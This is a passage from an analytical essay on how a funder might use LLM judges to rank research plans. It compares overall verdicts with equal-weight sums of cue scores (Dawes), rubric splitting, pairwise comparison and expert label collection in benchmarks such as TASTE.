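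The same risk arises in parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a 2026 pilot study, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human judges' decisions in 150 cases. The pilot could measure how closely the models followed the judges, but not whether the models or the judges were right about who would reoffend. In earlier work on a parole board's decisions, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without any rise in arrests. A model that agreed perfectly with that board would have kept the same low-risk people in prison as the board did.

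## One overall verdict, or separate scores added up

A funder who wants an LLM judge to rank 100 research plans can ask it for an overall verdict on each one, such as a 7 out of 10. Or the funder can ask it to score each plan on several cues, such as feasibility, importance, cost and the team's record, and then add up the scores with a formula. Formulas have done well compared with experts' overall verdicts, but many of them had weights fitted to past outcomes. The funder has almost no outcomes, so it needs to know whether adding up scores still works without fitted weights.

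### Weights without outcomes

Dawes calls a weighted sum of cues a *proper linear model* if its weights are the best fit to known outcomes, as in a regression. In an *improper linear model*, the weights are chosen some other way. They can be equal, set by intuition, or inferred from an expert's past verdicts, and Dawes also tried drawing them at random.

Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their eventual "professional self-actualization", which can't be measured. He thinks it very likely that self-actualization is related to intelligence, past accomplishment and the "ability to snow one's colleagues". An applicant's file contains a rough measure of each: a test score, a grade average and letters of recommendation. Dawes suggests that a committee that can't run a regression add up these measures instead of relying on intuition. The committee needs to know only which cues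 are relevant and whether a higher value on each is better or worse, and experts are good at judging both.

The Denver police department used this approach in the 1970s, when it wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. Opponents said these would cause far worse injuries, and both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers which effects mattered, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those effects: stopping a person from shooting back, causing serious injury, and harming bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three effects equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

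Equal weights only partly explain this result. When stopping power and harm were both considered, all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. In addition, the evidence that the new bullet was better came from the experts' ratings rather than from actual shootings.

### Dawes's five comparisons

Dawes collects five sets of predictions and compares judges with several kinds of weighted sum, all using the same cues. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

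| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
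| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

A *model of the judge* is a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own verdicts. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the direction of each cue. They drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times for each row, and averaged the results. Fitted weights look best on the cases used to fit them, so testing them on new cases is fairer.

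Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every row, and better than fitted weights on new cases in three of the four rows that have both figures. The exception is the psychiatric row, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per cue. The two rows on grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue. With so few cases, the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal ones. A funder with four cues would therefore need 60 to 80 finished plans. If it backs 10 five-year plans a year, collecting that many would take 10 to 12 years, and the sample would include none of the plans it turned down.

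Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges. This suggests that the judges had little useful sense of how much each cue mattered, beyond whether it signalled a higher or lower value. Their weights were clearly better than random only in the experiment where people guessed a value from an ellipse's size, shape and greyness. People in that experiment saw the right answer after every guess, while reviewers of research plans never get such prompt feedback.

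The row on faculty ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because its "outcome" was itself an expert verdict. In spring 1969, psychology professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 students whom the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. Dawes defends using these ratings by arguing that professors' impressions largely decide what job a student gets. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 also comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the 0.48 for equal weights.

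The other outcomes are not much better. Diagnoses and grades are also professionals' judgements, and the experimenters made up the formula that gave the ellipses their values. The table is good evidence that simple sums combine cues better than people do, but none of its outcomes resembles the success or failure of a five-year plan.

### Why a plain sum does so well

A formula that Dawes gives in a footnote explains most of this. It applies when every cue and the outcome have been rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the formula, $M$ is the number of cues, $r_i$ is the correlation between cue $i$ and the outcome, and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of cues.

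The covariance of the summed cues with the outcome is just the total of their separate correlations, $\sum r_i$. The variance of the sum includes 1 for each cue, plus the correlation of each cue with every other cue. There are $M(M-1)$ of those, so the variance is $M + M(M-1)\bar r$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives its validity:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\,\bar r}}$$

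Suppose the funder has four cues, each with a validity of 0.25, and any two of them correlate at 0.2. The top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is $\sqrt{4 + 12 \times 0.2} \approx 2.53$, so the sum has a validity of about 0.40, much higher than that of any single cue. Eight such cues would reach 0.46, but adding more could never raise the validity above 0.56, because each new cue overlaps with the others and so adds less than the one before.

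Getting the direction of a cue wrong does a lot of damage. Suppose the fourth cue is something reviewers like but that actually goes with failure. It has a validity of −0.25, though it still correlates at 0.2 with the other three. The top of the fraction falls to 0.5 and the validity of the sum falls to about 0.20. (If the fourth cue is a good one and somebody simply enters it with the wrong sign, its correlations with the others change sign too, and the result is 0.25.)

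Leaving out the fourth cue gives 0.37. On these figures, including it adds 0.03 if the funder has the direction right and subtracts 0.17 if it doesn't, so the funder should include it only if it is at least 85% sure of the direction. Novelty is one cue to be careful with, because researchers have found a negative correlation between rated novelty and later impact.

Getting the size of a weight wrong usually matters much less. Suppose two of the cues have a validity of 0.30 and two have 0.20. The best weights for the stronger pair are more than twice as large as for the weaker pair, but they raise the validity of the sum only to 0.41, from 0.40 with equal weights. Decision theorists call this a *flat maximum*, meaning that small changes to the best weights hardly change the predictions. Even with two unrelated cues $X$ and $Y$, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80. Weights matter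 more when the cues differ more in validity. If the four validities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best weights would reach 0.47, compared with 0.40 for equal weights.

All of this assumes that the scores have been standardised, meaning rescaled to have the same spread. Dawes compares an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades have almost no effect. The same problem can occur with an LLM judge's scores, where it is harder to notice. If the judge gives feasibility scores from 2 to 9 but rates nearly every plan 7 or 8 for importance, adding the raw scores ranks the plans mostly by feasibility.

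To standardise a cue, the funder subtracts the cue's average over the 100 plans and divides by its standard deviation. But if the importance scores differ only by noise, standardising magnifies the noise. And because the scores are now relative to the batch, the funder can't tell from them if all 100 plans are bad.

### When one flaw is fatal

Adding scores works best when a higher score on one cue is a good sign whatever the other scores are. Mild departures from this condition do little harm. The experimenters' formula for the ellipses multiplied the three features in pairs, yet a plain sum of the features correlated with it at 0.97.

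A sum of scores can fit research plans much worse. If a plan relies on frozen blood samples and the marker doesn't survive freezing, the plan won't work, but a sum of four cues can still rate it highly for its importance and excellent team. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a similar failure in Poland. An LLM judge had an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

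The funder can deal with this by first checking each plan for fatal flaws, as pass or fail, and then adding up scores only for the plans that pass. This also suits an LLM judge that is better at finding errors than at forecasting.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Models of the judge do surprisingly well, given that they contain only the judge's own habits. In Dawes's table, they beat the average judge in every row. In the psychiatric study behind the first row, the models beat 26 of the 29 psychologists they were based on.

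The lens model shows how this can happen. The reviewer in the earlier example had nearly the right weights ($G = 0.9$) but applied them somewhat unevenly ($R_s = 0.8$), which gave a validity of 0.36. A model of this reviewer uses the same weights in every case, so its $R_s$ is 1 and its validity is 0.45. The model also discards any insight the reviewer has beyond the cues. In this example, the reviewer would need a $C$ of about 0.17 to do as well as the model.

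Dawes knew of only one published exception, a study of bankruptcy. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for models built from their judgments, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. But some of the financial ratios they used had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled these ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average officer or model.

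It is less clear that a model of an LLM judge would beat the LLM judge. People apply their weights unevenly because they get tired or distracted, or because the last file was unusually good. But Norman and colleagues found that some LLM judges are almost perfectly repeatable. If a model of such a judge removed only random variation, it would barely improve on the judge.

But a judge can give the same verdict every time and still have an $R_s$ well below 1, because its verdicts may depend on things other than the cues. Suppose the funder's LLM judge reliably gives higher scores to polished prose. A model of the judge ignores polish, because polish isn't one of the cues. Ignoring it helps if polish has nothing to do with success, but hurts if careful writers also run careful projects, since polish would then help predict success. Averaging repeated runs can't remove a preference that appears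 in every run, and the funder can tell whether removing it is an improvement only by checking outcomes.

Equal weights beat the model of the judge in every row of Dawes's table, and they require no verdicts or model fitting. A funder that already has scores on each cue therefore has little reason to model its LLM judge, except to find out what influences its verdicts.

### How far a model's verdict follows its own scores

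*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely LLM judges' overall verdicts follow their scores on each criterion. Four models compared chatbot answers to 500 difficult questions. In the same response, each model gave scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. A plain weighted sum of the five scores explained about 70% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. In the lens model's terms, $R_s$ was roughly 0.84 and 0.26. Formulas that also allowed for curves and interactions explained 74% and about 10% of the variation.

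Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the instructions told the models to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that followed them perfectly would weigh safety differently for a medical question than for a coding question, and a single fixed formula would miss that. The rest of the gap could be noise or insight, and nothing in the study separates the two. Either way, a funder can't assume that a plan's rubric scores explain the overall verdict printed below them.

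Feuer and colleagues also found that the scores on different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. This undermines the case for adding them up, because the model would in effect be giving its overall verdict several times. If the funder's four cues correlated at 0.93 instead of 0.2, the validity of their sum would be 0.26 instead of 0.40, barely better than using one cue.

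Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, and the usual remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software for rubric-based judging that does this by default and also lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. But separate calls may not be enough. When Feuer and colleagues tried them, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same.

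Splitting a judgement into separate criteria doesn't make each criterion objective either. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models check research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The models disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts about whether a report listed the right things or went into enough depth, but on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis. A funder's most important cues are likely to be more like the critical analysis criteria.

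### Does splitting the rubric help?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared the two designs. In the simple version, a model used the full rubric to give each piece of work one grade. In the split version, another model had broken the rubric into six or nine smaller criteria, and an optimisation program had chosen their weights. The material included 235 school essays and 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The figures show the average distance from human grades as a fraction of the grading scale, so lower is better.

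| Model | Essays, one rubric | Essays, split | Harmful requests, one rubric | Harmful requests, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

Splitting did worse all ten times, though for GPT-4.1 on the essays the two were practically tied. This is a reason not to assume that more structure means better grades. It is weaker evidence against Dawes, because the split version wasn't the kind of sum he recommends. Its weights came from 85 artificial examples that language models had written and graded, with a human check at the end. There were only 9 to 14 examples per criterion, too few by Dawes's rule of thumb even if they had been real.

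The choice of target also favoured the single grade. The experts had graded the essays with a holistic rubric, so a model that gave one overall grade was doing the same task. Judging the replies to harmful requests was close to a yes-or-no question, since a chatbot either complies or refuses. A weighted sum of nine criteria tends to land in the middle of the scale, which probably accounts for some of the large errors on those replies. The table gives only the distance from the experts' grades, so it doesn't show which version ranked the essays better.

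Dev and colleagues also tested a method closer to an equal-weight sum. The model answered yes or no for one required element at a time, and a program counted the yeses. On 48 answers about biology, this reduced the error of the three smaller models (Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.263 to 0.155) but slightly raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a task about ordering DNA, it did worse than the single rubric for all five models. Splitting the rubric may help models that can't keep track of a long one, though many of these differences are within the margin of error. All five models are now old, and current ones may gain even less from splitting.

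### Learning the weights from human ratings

Some researchers train a small model to combine an LLM judge's scores. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each of 223 conversations between a person and a technical help system. One question asked about the user's overall satisfaction, and the others covered points such as conciseness and the quality of citations. GPT-3.5's direct answer about satisfaction correlated with the user's own rating at only 0.14. A small neural network, trained on other conversations to combine all nine answers, reached 0.35. With only the satisfaction answer as input, the network reached 0.21, so much of the gain came from the other eight questions.

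This study comes closer than most to predicting an outcome, because the raters were the system's users, and a help system exists to satisfy its users. But the network also learned each rater's personal habits, and without that part the correlation fell to 0.20. The result may be better evidence about learning individual tastes than about how to weight cues in general, and a research plan's success doesn't depend on any particular grader's tastes.

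The network did much better, at 0.72, when it also had the users' own answers to the other eight questions. Most of the lost accuracy here came from the model's poor scores on the separate questions rather than from how the network combined them. Dawes's experts, by contrast, were better at judging the separate factors than at combining them. A funder should therefore check whether its LLM judge scores feasibility well before deciding how much weight to give feasibility.

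In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression that predicts human scores from an LLM judge's written explanation and its original score. For summaries graded by Prometheus, a model built for judging, this cut the average squared error from 6.3 to 2.6, but the correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.323. With Llama as the judge, the error also fell, but the correlation dropped from 0.28 to 0.23. Both judges' correlations improved on a second dataset. Corrections like these can bring a judge's scores closer to human scores without making it any better at telling good work from bad.

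A flexible combining rule can also learn patterns that don't last. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out a simple case where the linear part of a rule stays the same in a new setting, but a more complicated part, made of thresholds and interactions, shrinks to a fraction $a$ of its former size. Using the complicated part at full strength changes the squared error in proportion to $1 - 2a$, so it helps only if more than half of the pattern carries over. For a rule fitted to plans from ten years ago, that could easily be untrue. A plain sum can also fail when conditions change, because the direction of a cue can reverse.

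### Comparing plans in pairs

An overall verdict can be a pairwise choice instead of a number, and people tend to find choosing easier than scoring. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks of the kind that large law firms do. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents that it was instructed to make excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the documents with rubrics written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

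| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The 0.91 reflects many lawyers' combined judgements, about 17 for each pair of quality levels in each task. A single lawyer's comparison is right 67% of the time, but if the judgements are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. A funder can't expect the same benefit from running one LLM judge 17 times, because the runs would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

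The advantage of comparing pairs also depended heavily on length. The better document was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues had the weaker documents rewritten to be longer, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons. The share of comparisons favouring the excellent document fell from 70% to 44%. If being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have picked it about 57% of the time with documents of equal length. That isn't far above the 54% for rubrics, although length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may not be bias, because longer legal work can cover more exceptions and so may be better.

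The rubrics had problems of their own. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so most criteria did not help separate the levels. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, better documents lost more points for errors and irrelevant material, perhaps because longer documents contain more to criticise. These deductions cancelled out much of the credit, and removing them improved the ranking substantially. Even so, all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended levels better by comparing pairs of documents than by scoring them with rubrics.

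*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* calls paired comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking work by quality. But it objects that the instructions behind the three levels raised or lowered every aspect of the writing together, so a general impression could tell them apart. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to capture that. Research plans are more like real answers, because one plan may have a brilliant question and a weak method while another has the reverse. Yang and colleagues tested documents with mixed strengths and found a similar advantage for paired comparison, but only with language models as judges.

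### What a match to human grades leaves open

Most of these studies count a judge as good if it reproduces human grades or, in the legal study, the quality levels that the researchers asked for. That can favour the wrong design. The reviewer in the earlier example had a validity of 0.36, while a formula using the same cues could reach 0.50. An LLM judge that copied all the reviewer's verdicts would also have a validity of 0.36, but it would correlate perfectly with those verdicts. The better formula would correlate with them at only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it would score lower than the copy on a test based on the reviewer's grades. Neither RAND's result nor the improvement in *LLM-Rubric* from learning raters' habits therefore shows the funder which design would predict success better.

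Yang and colleagues did not use the results of court cases because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad, and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. A method that predicted winners might therefore be measuring the strength of the case rather than the quality of the lawyer's work. That reasoning makes sense for grading lawyers, but a funder is choosing which plans to back. If a plan is likely to succeed because its problem is unusually tractable, the funder wants the score to reflect that, however well or badly the applicant writes. Evidence about which design recognises good work therefore applies only partly to predicting which plans will succeed.

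The funder can combine the two designs by treating the overall verdict as one more cue. In *LLM-Rubric*, dropping the direct question about satisfaction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.29, even though that question was a poor predictor alone. But an overall verdict overlaps with the other cues, so it has to predict outcomes fairly well to be worth including. Suppose it correlates at 0.5 with each of the funder's four cues. Under the equal-weight formula, adding it raises the validity of the sum above 0.40 only if its own validity is more than about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. The funder can't know the verdict's validity yet, but it can calculate it when the first plans finish if it stores the verdict and the cue scores separately.

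## Collecting expert judgements worth comparing with

Until its first plans finish, the funder can check its LLM judge only against human judgement. It could ask four experienced reviewers to score some of the 100 plans, then see how often the judge ranks pairs of plans the same way they do. But the reviewers will disagree with one another, so if the funder treats their average score as the truth, it may be testing its judge against noise.

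People who rate arguments have the same problem. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes agreement between raters as generally moderate. It also notes that some questions, such as whether an argument helps a group reach agreement, are less subjective than others, such as whether the argument is effective.

### How TASTE collected its labels

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, is a useful case because Baig and colleagues measured how each step of the collection affected agreement. They started with 93 project proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of filters, mostly run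 by models, cut each set to three. This left 45 questions and 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score, from 1 for a typical language model's idea to 5 for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about six minutes per proposal working alone and four in discussion, and the whole process took roughly 90 hours of expert time.

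Two people who have just talked will agree more, even if one has talked the other into a mistake. Baig and colleagues therefore split the four researchers into pairs and compared each one only with the two in the other pair, the *held-out* researchers, who hadn't heard the conversation.

### Which steps raised agreement

The table shows how often held-out researchers preferred the same proposal, for pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Guessing would give 50%.

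| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but this compares everyone's first opinions with only the confident opinions that remained after discussion. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, and selecting confident first opinions raised it only to 59%.

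The 68% comes from 58 comparisons. Even if these were independent, the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 80%, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 59% to 68% more than a quarter of the time. The improvement also varied between researchers. Agreement rose for all seven who had any confident opinions after discussion, but six of them contributed at most eight comparisons each. For the seventh, who contributed 30, it rose from 59% to 62%.

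There is some evidence that discussion does more than average out two people's errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores from confident first opinions with those of the discussion partner, agreement was 57%, no better than before. This sample was also small, with 44 comparisons.

The recorded conversations suggest that discussion can fix some disagreements but not others. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. About a third came from someone misreading the proposal, from confusing text, or from not knowing about earlier work, which a conversation can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

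A funder should treat disagreements about weights differently from disagreements about whether a technique will work. The weights depend on what the funder wants, so it can set them before anyone starts scoring. Expectations about the technique are forecasts, and pressing two experts to agree on a forecast hides how uncertain the outcome is.

### From scores to 92 pairs

Researchers confidently preferred one proposal over the other in few of the pairs within a question, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals from different questions. This was possible because the same researcher had scored both proposals from 1 to 5. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% within questions and from 64% to 79% across them. These criteria left 166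 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals in these pairs, so Baig and colleagues measured human agreement by drawing one held-out score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people. They then checked whether the proposal with the higher score was the one labelled better. The two matched 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where the scores weren't tied. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one held-out researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because two people may use the same scale differently. The figure also depends on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes, and ranged from 70% to 82% when these were chosen at random.

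The label on each pair is a single researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out comparisons from other experts went against the label, so a model marked wrong on those pairs agreed with the majority of those comparisons.

The 77% that Baig and colleagues describe as the accuracy of experienced researchers is a rate of agreement, and working out accuracy from it requires further assumptions.

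### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model saw both proposals and the researchers' rubric, and gave a probability that the researcher had preferred the first. Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so all the models except Fable 5 were within the range expected from guessing.

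Even Fable 5's result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because it is the best of 19. If 19 models had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60%. Two other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and when it could see the questions, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. The order of the other models means very little.

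The wording of the task could also change how the models ranked. In the main test, the models had to predict what a particular researcher thought. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average, and models that moved more tended to be less accurate. Some of this movement is random. Qwen3.7-Max moved by 25 points when the order changed, but also by 16 when it saw the same order again. Fable 5 moved by about four points in both cases. The benchmark averages each model's answers over both orders, which removes a consistent preference for one position but doesn't make the model better at judging the proposals.

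Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. This was the basis for 42% of their written justifications on pairs that shared a question, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the shared-question pairs. However, there are only 18 such pairs, and Fable 5 improved from 31% to 47%, which is still only about the level of guessing.

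**Examples.** Baig and colleagues also tried showing the models past scores and comments from the researchers. The figures are accuracy on the benchmark.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |

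Examples helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but hurt Opus 5. In their justifications, models often used the examples to infer a researcher's scoring habits. One justification included the observation that a certain researcher mostly gave 3s and saved 4s for security measurements on real software. Using such habits may be a good way to predict the researcher's scores, but it doesn't involve judging the proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore used the rubric without examples for their main results, even though Kimi K3 reached 66% with both, higher than any model did with the rubric alone.

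### What the comparison leaves out

Experts often disagree about safety proposals, so Baig and colleagues looked for cases where experts agree and used those as their standard for comparison. They add that a model that predicted expert opinion well could replace some of the feedback researchers now give one another.

Critics objected that the comparison was uneven, since the researchers could talk and revise while the models couldn't. The benchmark's creators replied that giving a model more time to reason is a better test than having it act out a conversation. But they accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that the models did worse than *pairs of researchers after a discussion*. Another objection was that the researchers had too little time, at ten minutes per proposal, and the models had too little information, since they couldn't search the web.

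Some critics also worried that AI companies would use such a benchmark to improve their models' research judgement in general, not just for safety. The creators thought this was uncertain, arguing that models would already be much better at hard-to-check tasks if practice on one carried over easily to others.

The filters create a more serious problem for a funder because they remove pairs of plans that look about equally good, which are the funder's hardest choices. Of 285 comparisons within questions after discussion, only 18 passed both the confidence filter and the two-point rule. In those 18, somebody saw a large difference between the plans. A judge that matched experts on them might be good at rejecting weak plans without being good at choosing between close ones.

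The 77% also depends on four proposals that appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. That eight-point gap is well within the margin of error for the remaining 52 pairs.

A language model wrote every proposal, which could distort the results in either direction. Only 14% of the researchers' scores were a 4 or 5, so the benchmark mostly separates poor ideas from middling ones. On the other hand, language models had already filtered the proposals several times, which probably removed many of the differences that models can detect. An LLM judge may therefore look worse on these proposals, as with Thorndike's top-scoring pilot trainees. The funder's 100 plans come straight from applicants, so neither effect necessarily applies to them.

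Baig and colleagues compared model-written proposals with human ones without the discussion and confidence steps. Each kind won about half the time. Since the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time, the result could mean that the proposals were equally good or that the reviewers were guessing.

### What the experts were rewarding

High agreement would still not show that the preferred proposals work out better. Baig and colleagues give one reason for doubt in an analysis where they had five leading models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel, then compared the answers with the researchers' labels.

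The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to favour proposals that the models rated as more novel (0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42).

Part of this comes from the instructions. The researchers were given a rubric that penalised ideas repeating published work and put little weight on whether a project would fit in four months, because mentors would adjust its scope later. That suits a brainstorming session better than a funder that wants plans to succeed, especially since ideas rated as more novel have sometimes had lower impact later. If the funder chose its judge by agreement with labels like these, it could end up with one that gives higher scores to new ideas that are hard to carry out. Before collecting any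 labels, the funder should check that its rubric covers the outcome it cares about.

### A conversation or a second look

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty with philosophical and strategic arguments. Nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is true, but people can often say whether an objection attacks a central part of the case for it and whether the objection succeeds. So they rated 951 critiques of short position texts on features such as centrality, strength, correctness and clarity, and gave each critique an overall score.

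Four to six people rated each of 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. They were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Individual raters' first scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, where 0 means identical ratings, and their final scores differed by 0.058 to 0.069. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the final average is calculated from the final scores. But the group also reached close agreement on the strength of one critique even though its members held opposite views on whether the critique's conclusion was true.

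One rater, Emery Cooper, also rechecked most of her scores before any discussion, which cut their distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of her first scores dated from earlier versions of the rubric, and she could consult LLM judges' ratings while rechecking, though she thought they added little. Still, this suggests that much of what people gain from discussion may come from reading the item again. TASTE can't separate the two effects, because nobody there rescored proposals without talking to a partner. A funder could test this by having half its reviewers discuss their scores and the other half recheck theirs alone. Rechecking alone takes less time and can't spread one reviewer's mistake to another.

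The argument dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so more than half of the arguments have only one rater. The estimate that a model could reach a correlation of at most about 0.85 with the experts comes from the roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a judge could score well partly by recognising who wrote each critique, because model-written critiques in the original set were disproportionately weak and long ones by the research team were almost always strong.

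### Telling good experts from poor ones

If two reviewers keep disagreeing, the funder wants to know which one to trust. Without outcomes, it can at least check whether each reviewer judges consistently, as someone measuring something would. Ashton (2018), in *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges*, treats both reliability and agreement with other judges as necessary for expertise.

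The *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio*, or CWS, needs only one judge. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain that an expert should give different scores to different items and similar scores to the same item when it comes round again. Either is easy alone. A reviewer who gives every plan a 6 is perfectly consistent, and one who scores at random spreads the plans out nicely. The ratio rewards doing both:

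$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{mean square between items}}{\text{mean square between repeats of the same item}}$$

Suppose a reviewer scores each of $n$ plans twice. Write $\bar x_i$ for the average of the two scores for plan $i$, $\bar x$ for the average of all the scores, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two scores for plan $i$. Then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\frac{2}{n-1}\sum (\bar x_i - \bar x)^2}{\frac{1}{2n}\sum d_i^2}$$

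Here are three reviewers who each score four plans twice, a few weeks apart.

| Plan | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9 | 9, 5 | 2, 3 |
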